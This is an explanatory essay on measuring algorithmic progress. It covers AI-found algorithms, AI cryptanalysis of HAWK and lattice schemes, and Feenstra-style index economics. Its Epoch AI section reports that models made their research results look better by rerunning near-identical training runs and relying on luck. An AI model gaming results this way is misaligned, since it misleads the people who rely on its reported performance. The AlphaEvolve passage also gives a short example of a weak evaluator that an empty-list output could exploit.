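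METR has to replace its tasks too. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to a METR (2026) progress report, so few were still difficult for better models. In January, METR (2026) introduced a revised set and recalculated the results for older models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The models hadn't changed, so the entire difference came from the choice of tasks and the uncertainty in the estimates, which can be large. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

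A longer horizon means a model can do longer tasks of the kinds METR tests, which are mostly in software, machine learning and security. The horizon doesn't measure how many other kinds of work the model can do. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress has been fastest in areas like coding and mathematics.

METR's November update added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update also included tasks that require judgment, and models were weaker at these than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

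## Algorithms found by AI systems

On METR's newest tasks, AI systems did better at work that a computer can score than at work that needs judgment. The search for faster algorithms is mostly work that a computer can score, because a program can check whether an answer is correct and count the steps it took. This makes the search well suited to AI, but it also affects whether AI produces faster solutions to fixed problems or wider problem coverage.

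### The search loop

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that improves programs by trial and error:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program, along with an evaluator, a separate program that scores any candidate solution.
2. The system picks some of the best programs so far and shows them to language models, which propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies a wide range of ideas, and a more powerful one supplies fewer but better ones.
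3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The system keeps the best correct programs and returns to step 2.

Suppose the starting program is bubble sort, and the evaluator counts comparisons on lists of 1,000 names. A candidate that sorts each half of the list and merges the results would score much better, so the system would keep it and build on it. But if the evaluator only checks the output for order, a program that returns an empty list would get a perfect score without making any comparisons.

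The search loop needs a way to score programs before it can start, though nobody has to understand why a program is fast. This favours problems that people have already stated precisely. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the evaluator. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer also supplies the instructions, starting code and evaluator before the search begins.

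This preparation can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A language model could write the evaluator too, but someone would still have to judge whether a high score means the program does what the user wants.

### Records on old problems

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in roughly 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent. In many of these problems, the goal is to find a better mathematical object. One is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 in 11 dimensions. This result improves the answer to an old problem without making an algorithm faster or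 widening the range of problems covered.

AlphaEvolve's best-known speedup is for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices. The standard method takes 64 multiplications, and Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, by making 15 changes to a program that searches for multiplication methods.

Saving one multiplication in 49 is a gain of 2 percent, but the gain compounds on larger matrices. A program can treat a large matrix as a 4-by-4 grid of smaller ones, then use the same method to multiply those. With 4,096 rows, it can do this six times, which cuts the total by 12 percent, from 13.8 billion multiplications to 12.2 billion. Sherry and Thompson still wouldn't count this as an improvement, because the impractical Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm already had a lower exponent.

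The gains in Google's own software were also modest. AlphaEvolve made one routine used to train the company's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which shortened training by 1 percent. The routine therefore took up about a twentieth of the training time. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity, which is worth a lot of money at that scale.

AlgoTune, a 2025 benchmark, measures speedups on a fixed set of about 150 numerical tasks. Each task comes with a reference program built on standard libraries, and a model has to write a faster one that still gives valid answers. In the original tests, the models' programs were on average about 1.7 times as fast as the reference programs. The gains came from better code, such as a more suitable library routine, and AlgoTune concludes that the models failed to find new algorithms. These speedups are therefore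 more like tuning the matrix program in C than like switching from bubble sort to merge sort.

Developers outside Google have built open versions of AlphaEvolve's loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. It also outperforms two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 6 of 9. These comparisons test every system on the same problems, so they can't show whether any of them would be useful on a wider range.

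### When a better score means wider coverage

Most of the uses described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, also improve existing software. The chemistry software company Schrödinger made some of its models about four times as fast, and the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. But the same loop can widen coverage if the score measures how many cases a program can solve.

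Electricity grid operators want the cheapest way to run their power stations without overloading any line. Google had trained a neural network to suggest solutions, but only 14 percent of them stayed within all the limits. AlphaEvolve's changes raised that share to more than 88 percent.

When the neural network's suggestions fail, they need time-consuming further processing. If that processing finds a valid solution anyway, the improvement saves the operator time but solves no new cases. The neural network on its own, however, now covers about six times as many cases.

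AlphaEvolve's work on quantum computing is a clearer gain in coverage, because it made a known problem feasible on a new type of machine. AlphaEvolve found circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier optimised designs, which allowed complex molecular simulations to run on Google's Willow quantum processor.

### Answers to long-standing questions

By October 2026, AI systems were also proving theorems about how fast any algorithm could be. One result concerned 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each rule involves at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant.

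OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. A Claude model had independently found a faster algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows as n log log n / √(log n) instead of n (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Even with a constant factor of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the exponent for a million variables would fall only from 1,000,000 to about 967,000.

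The actual algorithm doesn't achieve even that. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination of variable values on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the rules of the formula). No computer could store a larger input. Practical SAT solvers did the reverse, making large gains without improving the worst case.

The result has a bigger effect on what theorists know about limits. If ETH is false, so is the stronger conjecture SETH, and the argument for an n² limit on sequence alignment no longer holds. Even then, a substantially faster method may not exist.

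On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results, including a matrix multiplication algorithm that lowered the best known exponent to 9/4 (2.25). According to Aaronson (2026) in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, OpenAI's AI proved in November that no algorithm can have a lower exponent. This closes the gap that Liu had recorded for the problem.

For matrices with 4,096 rows, going from n³ to n^2.25 would reduce the number of operations by a factor of 512 if the constant factors were equal. But a large constant factor could cancel the gain, as with Coppersmith–Winograd.

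The October release also contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, this implies that many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method does. AI is therefore ruling out some future speedups as well as finding new ones. People had posed all of these questions decades earlier.

### Attacks on encryption

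Codebreaking, like algorithm search, suits AI because a computer can check the results, for example by testing whether a recovered key works. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a better attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which show who sent a message. Claude Mythos Preview developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026).

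| Version of HAWK | Estimated work before | Estimated work after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 4.4 trillion |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 8 × 10³¹ |

The smallest of these speedups, for HAWK-256, is the only one that makes an attack practical. If each unit of work took one step on the laptop from the earlier examples, breaking HAWK-256 would have taken 5,800 years before the speedup and would now take 46 minutes. HAWK-512 had a larger speedup, but breaking it would still take about 10¹⁷ years.

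The HAWK-256 result also shows that a faster algorithm can reduce coverage. An encryption or signature scheme is usable only while nobody can solve the underlying problem quickly, so the algorithm that let attackers solve a new problem also removed a method for producing short, secure signatures.

A more general result followed in November, when Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found a quantum algorithm for problems on certain lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, often in hundreds of dimensions, and some encryption relies on it being hard to find the grid point closest to a given position. Several US standards use structured lattices, which consist of k components of size n and are more efficient than generic ones.

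According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored this structure. Their running time grows exponentially with the size of the lattice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, gives the new running time as n^(O(log n)) for a fixed k. This quasi-polynomial running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

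At n = 256, the size used in the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, n^(log₂ n) is only 2^64. But CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to attack the smallest versions of these standards. The factor hidden in the exponent must therefore be at least 16. The table uses 16 and compares the result with an older attack, assumed to take 2^(n/2) steps.

| n | Older attack, 2^(n/2) | New attack, n^(16 log₂ n) |
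|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1,600 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,704 |

The new attack needs fewer steps than the older one only above about n = 4,800, where both need about 2^2,390 steps. The standards use values of n from 256 to 1,024. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach higher security levels by raising k rather than n. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Aaronson's observation that the attack's running time is exponential in a polynomial of k, so the attack becomes much harder at those levels.

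The algorithm therefore doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Even so, CIRG expects further improvements to the new attack and recommends that users choose the highest security level their application can support. CIRG also mentions that the refutation of ETH gives slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, another case where a reduction turns a faster algorithm for one problem into a faster algorithm for another.

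### Can models invent a training method?

Research on AI itself is a harder test, because experiments are expensive and their scores vary by chance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models tried to match a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO is a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

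GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access, and had to develop a new method that beat a strong existing one. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower, and at equal running times it achieved only 15 percent. It also appeared to copy methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

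Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and relying on luck. If a change to the training method has no effect, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the true average. A matrix multiplication algorithm can't benefit from luck in this way, because a program can prove that the algorithm works for every input.

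GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still didn't match the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. So implementing a known idea was also difficult, at least in these runs. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have, and a test based on one invention can't establish a general success rate.

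Epoch AI also gave the models the goal, the method to beat and the measure of success, so a successful model would have produced a better solution to a problem it hadn't chosen. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes research as a whole from the narrow, easily verified tasks on which agents have made progress. METR came closer to asking models to pose a problem when it asked, unsuccessfully, for new tests of AI systems.

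### Programs for small and rare problems

AI can also widen coverage without inventing an algorithm or posing a research problem. Many tasks have no program because one would have too few users to justify the cost of writing it, and AI can write these programs.

Suppose a choir director spends two hours a month scheduling rehearsals around the singers' other commitments. If a program to do this would take 40 hours to write, it would have to be used for 20 months to save that much time. If an AI system reduces the writing to one hour of the director's time, the program saves more time than that in the first month.

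The program might just translate the schedule into rules for a SAT solver, as in the exam example, and the director wouldn't need to know that SAT solvers exist. Easier programming can therefore extend old algorithms to many more problems.

The size of the gain depends greatly on whether we count problems or users. Suppose the most common problem has a million users, the second has half a million, the third has a third of a million, and so on. If a program is worth writing only for at least 100 users, 10,000 problems get a program. If programming becomes a hundred times cheaper, one user is enough, and a million problems get a program.

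The number of problems covered grows a hundredfold, but the number of users, counting each person once for every problem they have, rises only 47 percent, from 9.8 million to 14.4 million. The benefit probably rises by even less, because many of the added programs are barely worth writing.

Checking also limits the savings. If the time to write a program falls from 40 hours to one but checking it still takes 10, the total falls from 50 hours to 11, a factor of only about 4.5. A popular library has many users who can report its mistakes, while a program for one choir may have only the director to notice them. Errors in a rehearsal schedule are easy to spot, but errors in a tax calculation may go unnoticed for years. Coverage will probably grow fastest where answers are easy to check, which is also where AlphaEvolve works best.

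The recent rise in releases on the Python Package Index is weak evidence for this argument, because many of those packages may duplicate existing ones and the choir director would probably never publish the scheduling program.

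## Putting speedups and coverage on one scale

The choir director's program adds one to the number of problems that computers can handle, while making a sorting routine ten times as fast leaves that number unchanged. The first gain is a count and the second is a ratio of running times, so adding or multiplying them is meaningless. To compare them, we need a unit that applies to both, such as the cost of getting a given amount of benefit from computing.

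Economists have the same difficulty with prices. A price index compares what the same goods cost in two periods, but a new good has no earlier price. Leaving new goods out biases the index, and Jerry Hausman concluded that doing so made the US consumer price index significantly too high.

In 1940 John Hicks proposed filling the gap with an estimate of the price at which buyers would have wanted none of the good (Diewert and Feenstra, 2022, *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*). If the director would pay up to $30 a month for the scheduling program, its missing earlier price is about $30 a month. This also gives a sensible price for solving problems that were once infeasible. The earlier price of one of Knuth's search trees is the most that anyone would have paid for it, rather than the cost of 40 billion years of computing.

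### Feenstra's correction

Estimating Hicks's price separately for every new good is hard. Feenstra (1994), in *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices*, avoided this by looking at where people spend their money. If they move spending from old goods to new ones, the new goods must benefit them, and the size of the benefit depends on how easily the old goods could have done the same job. His formula is

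cost ratio = index for continuing items × (L₁ / L₀)^(1/(s − 1))

The cost ratio is the cost of a given benefit in the second period divided by its cost in the first. Continuing items are those available in both periods, and L₀ and L₁ are their shares of total spending in the first and second periods. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily items replace one another. If one item becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, people buy about s percent more of it relative to the other.

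The formula assumes that s is the same for every pair of items. In that case, the cost of one unit of benefit is

cost = (sum of b × p^(1 − s) over all items)^(1/(1 − s))

where p is an item's price and b reflects its quality or appeal. Each item's share of spending equals its own term divided by the sum. If continuing items receive a share L of spending, the full sum is therefore their part of the sum divided by L. This makes the cost with all items equal to the cost with only continuing items, multiplied by L^(1/(s − 1)). Dividing the second period's cost by the first period's gives Feenstra's formula.

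Under this assumption, people would buy at least a tiny amount of a new item at any price, so Hicks's price is infinite. The gain is still finite if s is greater than 1. If s is 1 or below, every item is essential, so nobody could have got any benefit before the new one arrived. Feenstra and Shiells (1996), in *Bias in U.S. Import Prices and Demand*, therefore require s to exceed 1.

### A worked example

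Suppose a research group uses computers to solve two problems, and the cost of an hour of computing stays the same. A new algorithm solves the first problem ten times as fast, while the second gets no faster. If the two problems have equal weight, the average speedup is the geometric mean, √(10 × 1) ≈ 3.16.

The group also starts solving problems that had no usable algorithm before, and these take up 40 percent of its computing budget. The two old problems' share of the budget falls from 100 percent in the first period to 60 percent in the second, so L₀ = 1 and L₁ = 0.6. With s = 3, the correction is 0.6^(1/2), or 0.775. The coverage gain is 1/0.775 = 1.29, and the total gain is 3.16 × 1.29 = 4.08.

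The two gains multiply, so we can compare them by taking logarithms. Coverage contributes ln 1.29 / ln 4.08, or 18 percent of the total. With s = 1.5, the same 40 percent of spending gives a coverage gain of 2.78, which raises coverage's share to 47 percent.

| s | Speed gain | Coverage gain | Total gain | Coverage's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.16 | 12.9 | 40.7 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 3.16 | 2.78 | 8.78 | 47% |
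| 2 | 3.16 | 1.67 | 5.27 | 31% |
| 3 | 3.16 | 1.29 | 4.08 | 18% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.06 | 3.35 | 5% |

Every row uses the same algorithms and budget, and only s differs. Coverage contributes more than speed when s is below about 1.44. A high s would suit a new exam-scheduling program whose rules differ slightly from those of an existing program. A low s would suit the first program for translating languages, because nothing else a computer could do was a good substitute for it.

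The weights matter as much as s. With s = 3, if the faster problem has a weight of 10 percent, the speed gain is 10^0.1, or 1.26, and coverage's share rises from 18 to 53 percent. If its weight is 90 percent, the speed gain is 7.94 and coverage's share falls to 11 percent.

Economists weight each item by a kind of average of its shares of spending in the two periods. But spending responds to the speedup: with s = 3, a tenfold fall in cost raises the ratio of spending on the faster problem to spending on the other by a factor of 100. Equal weights therefore describe a group that spent a tenth as much on the faster problem as on the other before the speedup, and ten times as much afterwards. If the group had initially spent the same amount on each, the speed gain would be 7.1 instead of 3.16.

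We can also estimate s from how much relative spending changes after a speedup. If it doubled after a tenfold speedup, s would be 1 + log₁₀ 2, or about 1.3. If it didn't change, s would be 1 and Feenstra's formula wouldn't apply.

Assuming a single s can also exaggerate the benefit of new items. Feenstra and Shiells found that it makes the gain from a new item about twice as large as another common model does. Diewert and Feenstra tested it on sales of frozen juice at one grocery store, where it gave gains about six times as large as a more flexible model did. In the example with s = 3, halving the logarithm of the coverage gain would cut coverage's share from 18 to 10 percent.

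### Where one problem ends and another begins

Splitting one problem into ten adds nine to a count of problems, even if no algorithm has changed. It can also inflate the coverage gain calculated with Feenstra's formula. Suppose sorting takes 40 percent of spending in both periods, and a cataloguer divides it into ten problems that take 4 percent each. If one is treated as the old sorting problem and the other nine as new, L₁ is 0.64. With s = 3, this gives a coverage gain of 1.25 from relabelling alone.

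The remedy is to exclude sorting from the continuing items in both periods. Then L₀ and L₁ are both 0.6, and the correction is 1. Feenstra and Shiells did this with US import categories, which officials had split as products became more varied. For example, officials created separate television categories for colour sets and different screen sizes. The method works only if someone notices each split, and frequent splits can leave few continuing items to measure.

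*Variety Growth Welfare* (2016) describes a much larger application to US imports, with 30,000 estimates of s and an index designed so that splitting categories arbitrarily does not distort it. With new varieties included, measured import prices fell 1.2 percentage points a year faster than without them.

However, the split between speed and coverage depends on which set of continuing items we use, even though Feenstra's formula gives the same total gain for any set if the model is right. With s = 3 and only the two old problems from the example, spending on the first goes from a tenth of spending on the second to ten times as much.

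| | Both problems count as continuing | Only the second counts as continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of continuing items, before and after | 100%, 100% | 91%, 9% |
| Speed gain | 3.16 | 1 |
| Coverage gain | 1 | 3.16 |
| Total gain | 3.16 | 3.16 |

In the right-hand column, the cataloguer has decided that the new algorithm changed the first problem into a different one. The whole gain now counts as coverage instead of speed, although the users and their computers are the same. As with counting sort, the result depends on how we classify the problem, and even perfect data wouldn't change that.

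The formula does help with problems that count as both speedups and wider coverage. Going from 2¹⁰⁰ steps to 100³ was a speedup of about 10²⁴. With a fixed weight of 1 percent in an average, that speedup would add a factor of 1.74. If we instead treat the problem as new and it attracts 1 percent of spending, it adds a factor of 1.005 with s = 3. The 1.005 reflects how much people use the method, while the 1.74 mostly reflects how slow the old method was.

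### What the available data can't tell us

Sherry and Thompson measure speedups using step counts at chosen input sizes. Their only test of a problem's importance is whether a textbook author discusses it, so a method that runs billions of times a day counts the same as one that hardly anyone runs. Feenstra's formula requires the share of spending on each problem, and nobody collects that for computing as a whole.

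Supercomputer logs come closest to putting speedups and coverage on one scale. *NERSC-10 Workload Analysis* (Austin, Bhimji and colleagues, 2020) examined a year of work at NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre. The top ten programs used half of the computing time and the top fifty used 84 percent, while more than 600 others shared the rest. VASP, which simulates materials at the atomic scale, used the most, at 19.8 percent.

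Weights from one centre don't necessarily suit another. NSC (2014) found that VASP used 36.6 percent of the computing time in a month of logs from a Swedish supercomputer. Gromacs, which simulates molecules, used 10 percent there but 0.9 percent at NERSC. If VASP became twice as fast, an average weighted by computing time would rise by 15 percent at NERSC and by 29 percent at the Swedish centre.

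The weights also depend on whether usage is measured in jobs or computing time. Python appeared in about a quarter of NERSC's jobs but used only 4.2 percent of its computing time, because most of those jobs were small. Weighting by time would make Python look unimportant, though many researchers depended on it.

These shares are also measured by program rather than by problem. Austin and colleagues regrouped the top fifty programs by algorithm because many did similar things, which brings the shares closer to those the formula requires. NERSC's published summary for 2024 instead divides computing time by funding office and scientific discipline, and these categories can hide both new problems and changes in method.

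Still, the records allow a rough estimate of the coverage gain. Biosciences first appeared in NERSC's workload in 2012, at 4 percent of the total, and stayed at that share. If we treat the whole field as new, L₁ is 0.96, and the coverage gain is 2 percent with s = 3 or 8.5 percent with s = 1.5. But biologists had been using computers elsewhere for decades, so this measures wider coverage at NERSC more than in computing generally. NERSC's workload is also unrepresentative of other users. In 2017, the main machine learning libraries took up less than 0.3 percent of it.

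Averaging speedups requires weights even for a single problem if people solve it at different sizes. Suppose half the lists that a company sorts have 1,000 names and half have a million. Switching from bubble sort to merge sort makes sorting the short lists 50 times faster and the long ones 25,000 times faster. The geometric mean, with every list weighted equally, is about 1,100. But the total number of comparisons falls by a factor of about 25,000, because the long lists account for nearly all the work. Textbook data don't show how often people sort lists of each length.

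In AI, the measured speedup similarly depends on the score a model has to reach. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* shows that the time for the required computation to halve can differ by about a factor of ten between thresholds. Researchers can fit a formula that averages over thresholds, but this takes a lot of data and assumes a particular relationship between computation and performance. Measured progress also depends on which measure of performance is used. Prediction scores improved fairly steadily for years, while the length of text that models could handle grew slowly until around 2022 and then rose sharply.

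Government statistics have similar gaps. The US agency that compiles import prices asks firms how much they spend on a product only when it first selects the product. Feenstra and Shiells had to use spending by country instead, and estimated that the official index was rising 1 to 2 percentage points a year too fast. For algorithms, researchers would need repeated records of which problems people solve, at what size and with which method, and some measure of what the answers are worth.

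### Unused methods and free software

A published algorithm that nobody uses adds one to a count of solved problems. But it attracts no spending, so it doesn't change L₁ and adds nothing under Feenstra's formula. This is correct for a measure of users' gains. If people adopt the algorithm twenty years later, the gain appears then.

The index for continuing problems also has to track the methods in use. An index built from the history of published records would be wrong even if it were weighted by actual spending.

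Free software has the opposite problem, because people may benefit greatly from something they never pay for. Stack Overflow's *Forget Moore's Law. Algorithms drive technology forward* (2021) describes an "algorithmic commons" of methods that programmers take from research papers and other public sources. They still pay for the computing needed to run these methods, so computing costs can stand in for the missing prices. This works reasonably well for a supercomputer simulation, but badly for a scheduling program that runs in a fraction of a second.

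Suppose 1,000 people each use one cent's worth of computing a month to run such a program. Their recorded spending would total $10 a month. If each person would pay $5 a month to keep the program, it is worth $5,000 a month to them. Feenstra's formula is based on the $10, so it would give almost no coverage gain.

Surveys and experiments could supply the larger figure. Diewert, Fox and Schreyer (2019), in *Experimental Economics and the New Commodities Problem*, adapt a method for valuing free goods to new goods, free or not. The method uses experiments to measure how much households are willing to pay. This could work for a popular application, but probably not for a sorting routine inside it, since most people wouldn't know the routine was there.

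Spending is also unreliable when users don't face a market price. Feenstra and Shiells warn that their correction shouldn't apply to goods shipped within one company, because the internal price may have little to do with the goods' value. Such shipments made up roughly half of US imports in the 1980s. The same problem arises when a company assigns time on its computers to its own departments, or when a research centre gives scientists free computer time.

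### Better products and new products in the wider economy

Growth economists have tried to separate improvements to existing products from the creation of new ones. Their first difficulty is that progress can slow on every existing product without slowing overall if people keep inventing new kinds of product.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. In its main example, Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind it grew 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. The main alternative estimates of that factor ranged from 8 to 26, depending on which companies' research the paper included. Research productivity for crop yields also fell, by around 5 percent a year.

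Bloom and colleagues test whether a sequence of new technologies has kept overall research productivity constant, even if each one, such as steam engines, electric power or semiconductors, ran into diminishing returns. In the extreme case where all growth comes from new product lines, a constant number of researchers should be able to sustain a constant growth rate for the whole economy. Instead, US research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

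Official productivity figures rely on price indexes, so they may miss some of the benefit of new goods. Even so, to cancel a 41-fold decline in research productivity, recent growth would have to be 41 times as fast as measured, which is hard to believe. The test is good evidence that new products haven't kept research productivity constant, but it doesn't measure what share of growth they provided.

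Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, estimate that share for private US firms outside farming. They separate new products from two kinds of improvement: a firm improving its own product, and "creative destruction", in which a firm improves a rival's product and takes over the market for it.

| Share of productivity growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
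|---|---|---|---|
| Firms improve their own products | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Creative destruction | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| New products | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |

Improvements account for at least 87 percent of growth in every decade. In information and communication technology, new products contributed 2.9 percent from 1993 to 2003, when the sector's productivity was growing by 26 percent a year.

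These estimates are indirect because no dataset lists every firm's products. Garcia-Macia and colleagues infer innovation from changes in employment. In their model, a firm grows much more when it takes over a rival's product than when it improves its own. Average firm size barely changed, so they infer growth in the number of products from growth in total employment. Employment growth slowed from 2.4 to 0.5 percent a year, which is the main reason the estimated contribution of new products fell. If software companies released more products without hiring more people, this method would not count the additional products.

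The split between the two kinds of improvement depends on the method. Replacing observed job changes with those implied by firms' productivity raised the share from creative destruction in the last decade from 23 to 49 percent, while new products still accounted for only 10 percent. Using yearly instead of five-yearly job changes raised new products' share for the first decade to 23 percent, their highest in any of these estimates. The authors call their conclusions tentative, partly because they depend on the model.

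They also had to choose a value for s, and chose 4. In their model, as in Feenstra's formula, output per worker rises with the number of products raised to the power 1/(s − 1). If the number of products doubled with no change in average quality, output per worker would rise 26 percent with s = 4 and 100 percent with s = 2. The estimated quality of new products was also well below average, which further reduced their contribution.

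These percentages don't carry over to algorithms. The value of s may be quite different for computing problems than for shops and manufactured goods, and a new algorithm needn't create jobs in proportion to its usefulness. What counts as new also differs. Garcia-Macia and colleagues suggest that a new Walmart store may be like a new product because it offers its neighbourhood something distinct. A theorist would call it another copy of the same thing, just as a feed producer's first linear program was another instance of Dantzig's problem.

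The warning against judging the whole from its parts does apply to algorithms. Fewer improvements per textbook problem since the 1970s wouldn't establish that algorithmic progress as a whole has slowed. Bloom and colleagues could check the corresponding claim against productivity figures for the entire economy, but there is no comparable overall measure for algorithms. The unit of progress Bloom and colleagues use is also harder to apply. They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage on average, but the percentage gain from replacing an n² method with an n log n one varies with input size.

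Feenstra's formula applies to algorithms only if users can choose between the problems it covers. Shoppers can buy more of one good and less of another, but a program usually has to run all its routines. Suppose a navigation app spends half its time sorting places and half finding routes. If sorting becomes ten times as fast, its share of the running time falls from 50 to 9 percent, whereas the formula assumes that spending shifts towards goods that have become cheaper. When routines are used in fixed proportions, s is 0. If the app then gained a new feature that took 40 percent of its time, the formula would count this as a 1.67-fold slowdown. It would make more sense to apply the formula to whole tasks, such as planning a journey, and to measure how much faster each task runs with all its routines.
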